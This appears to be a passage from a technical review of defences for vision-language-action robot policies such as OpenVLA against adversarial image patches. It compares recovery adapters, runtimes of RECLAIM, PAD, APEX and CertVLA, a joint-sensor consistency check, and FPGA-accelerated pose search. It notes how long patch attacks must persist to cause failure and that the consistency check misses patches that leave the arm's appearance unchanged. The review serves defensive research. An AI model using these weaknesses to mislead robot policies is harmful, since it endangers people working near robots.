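Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra parameters for the policy. They collected situations in which the original policy would succeed if the patch disappeared but fail if it stayed. The adapter learned to produce, with the patch in view, the actions the original policy would have chosen without it. In the test, they activated the adapter a fixed number of chunks after a new patch appeared, and left the patch in view until the end.

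| Policy | Long, after 1 chunk | Long, after 5 chunks | Goal, after 1 chunk | Goal, after 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| With recovery adapter | 47.4 | 20.5 | 88.1 | 39.3 |
| With ordinary adversarial training | 48.7 | 21.8 | 85.7 | 45.2 |

These percentages come from only 26 episodes on Long and 28 on Goal, averaged over three training runs for the two trained policies. The special training data made no clear difference, since ordinary adversarial training did about as well. A delay of four chunks, or 1.6 seconds, reduced performance by far more than the methods differed from each other.

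The delay is partly artificial, because the adapter doesn't detect attacks and the experimenters chose when to switch it on. On clean images, the policy with the adapter succeeded in 93.3% of 30 episodes on Long, the same rate as the original policy. An engineer could therefore avoid the delay by leaving the adapter on all the time, although Wu and colleagues don't report testing this, or testing patches optimised against the adapted policy. Delay is mainly a problem for defences that have to detect an attack first or examine each image at length.

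### How long do the defences take?

At 20 movements per second, a policy that outputs one movement at a time has 50 milliseconds for each. OpenVLA takes longer than that even without a defence. Zhu and colleagues timed it on an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card, together with RECLAIM and two other methods that repair the image. The last column shows their average times multiplied by 280, the step limit for the Object suite. At 20 steps per second, 280 steps would take 14 seconds.

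| Defence | Average time per control step | Time for 280 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 s | 1.2 minutes |
| RECLAIM | 0.55 s | 2.6 minutes |
| PAD, faster version | 2.42 s | 11 minutes |
| APEX | 6.26 s | 29 minutes |

RECLAIM takes 548.9 milliseconds per step on average. Most steps take 263 milliseconds, but every twentieth step includes a full search for patches and repairs, which takes 5.85 seconds. A patch that came into view just after one search could influence the robot for almost 20 steps before the next. That is about two and a half of OpenVLA-OFT's chunks, and Wu and colleagues measured a substantial loss by that point.

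The published success rates probably don't include any of this delay. Zhu and colleagues limit each task by control steps, not seconds, and a simulator of this kind normally advances only when it receives an action, so the scene would stand still during the 5.85 seconds. This is realistic for a can on a table, provided the arm stops too. If the arm continued with its last command, the delay would last about 15 chunks, three times as long as the longest attack in the persistence study.

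Certified defences can be slower still. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers different parts of the image with masks and runs the policy on each version. If the action for one masked image stays nearly the same whichever second mask is added, the defence accepts that action. As long as the patch is no larger than a set size, at least one of the second masks must hide it completely, so the accepted action is provably close to one that the patch couldn't influence. With 64 masks, one of the paper's settings, even the quickest successful check takes 66 runs of the policy. At OpenVLA's speed, that would take about 17 seconds if the runs happened one after another, though a graphics card can process several at once. On a real robot, the defence raised success under attack from 4 to 6 out of 10 trials, a difference that could easily be chance.

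A check against the joint sensors should take much less computation. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* computes where the arm should appear in the image and compares this with where the policy's image features place it. The policy has to compute those features anyway, and the method needs to find the patch and block it out only after an alarm. The paper describes the method as lightweight but gives no running times. In tests with a real arm putting a toy duck in a bowl, the method raised the number of successes under attack from 5 to 16 out of 20 trials, compared with 19 without an attack.

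### Faster hardware for generative inference

Chen and colleagues report that each round of GRIP's search took about 60 milliseconds on graphics cards of the time, a GTX 1080 or an RTX 2070. The search usually settled after about 150 rounds, or 9 seconds, and all 400 rounds took 24 seconds. Even at 9 seconds each, separate searches for six objects would take nearly a minute.

The Brown group tried to speed up this kind of search with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for one job. A graphics card normally renders a complete depth image for each pose, stores it and compares it with the camera's. On the FPGA, several small circuits each handle one pose and compare each pixel as soon as they compute it. This avoids storing the image and moving it between processors.

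Liu, Calderoni and Bahar built the first version in 2020 with a simple score like the SAND filter's. Liu, Derman and colleagues added GRIP's edge comparison later that year. The table gives the time and energy for one round of the search, but the figures for the simple score cover only rendering and matching. The Titan Xp is a powerful desktop graphics card, and the Jetson TX2 is a low-power computer for robots.

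| Version | Measure | Titan Xp | Jetson TX2 | FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | Time | 10–16 ms | 189–245 ms | 17–25 ms |
| | Energy | 1.36 J | 0.78 J | 0.07 J |
| With edges | Time | 87–150 ms | 1,240–2,302 ms | 66–100 ms |
| | Energy | 11.8 J | 6.7 J | 0.29 J |

The FPGA saves a lot of energy, which is important for a robot that runs on a battery. With edges, 150 rounds would use about 44 joules on the FPGA and 1,770 on the Titan. The gain in speed is much less certain. Brown University describes the later design as 30% faster than a high-end graphics card, but the comparison is with the group's own program for the Titan. The FPGA averages 76 milliseconds per round, so 150 rounds take over 11 seconds. Chen and colleagues had reported a faster 60 milliseconds per round a year earlier on ordinary graphics cards, although the two programs may not have done exactly the same work.

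The version with the simple score needed about 50 rounds, or one second per object. Liu, Calderoni and Bahar call this real time because an arm movement takes a few seconds, so the robot can find the next object while it moves the current one. Both papers tested the chip on recorded scenes, not on a working robot. *Real-Time, Energy-Efficient, Sampling-Based Optimal Control via FPGA Acceleration* (Desai, Plancher and Bahar, 2026) uses the same kind of hardware to choose a robot's movements instead of recognising objects.

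NeMo, with its 8 seconds per image, and DiffPure are too slow for continuous control as well.

### Robots that can wait and robots that can't

A robot that picks cans off a table can take one image, wait 10 or even 20 seconds for the check to finish, and only then start moving. It hasn't moved before then, so there is nothing to undo. GRIP suits this kind of work, and so would a slow purifier if it were reliable. The main drawback is lost productivity, since a robot that waits 20 seconds before every five-second movement is idle most of the time. The result also goes out of date if someone moves the can during the check.

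A robot that hands a cup to a person or works next to moving hands has no such choice. A hand moving at 20 cm per second travels more than a metre during a full RECLAIM search. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a slow defence can reduce the control rate enough to cause the collisions it was meant to prevent. Even one round of GRIP takes longer than the 50 milliseconds available, so GRIP couldn't recheck the scene before every movement.

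For the many tasks between these extremes, it makes sense to combine a fast check with a slow one. The robot could compare its joint sensor readings with the image at every step, stop at the first sign of a mismatch, and run the generative search while the arm is still. This would keep most attacks short, and the persistence study suggests that an attack's duration matters most. It would miss an attack that changes what the robot recognises on the table but not how it sees its own arm.

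False alarms would also stop the robot unnecessarily. At the threshold used for OpenVLA, the joint-sensor check wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean images on average. At nearly four images a second, that is one unnecessary stop about every 16 seconds, if errors in successive images are independent. Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce the number of stops but delay each one by roughly another quarter of a second.
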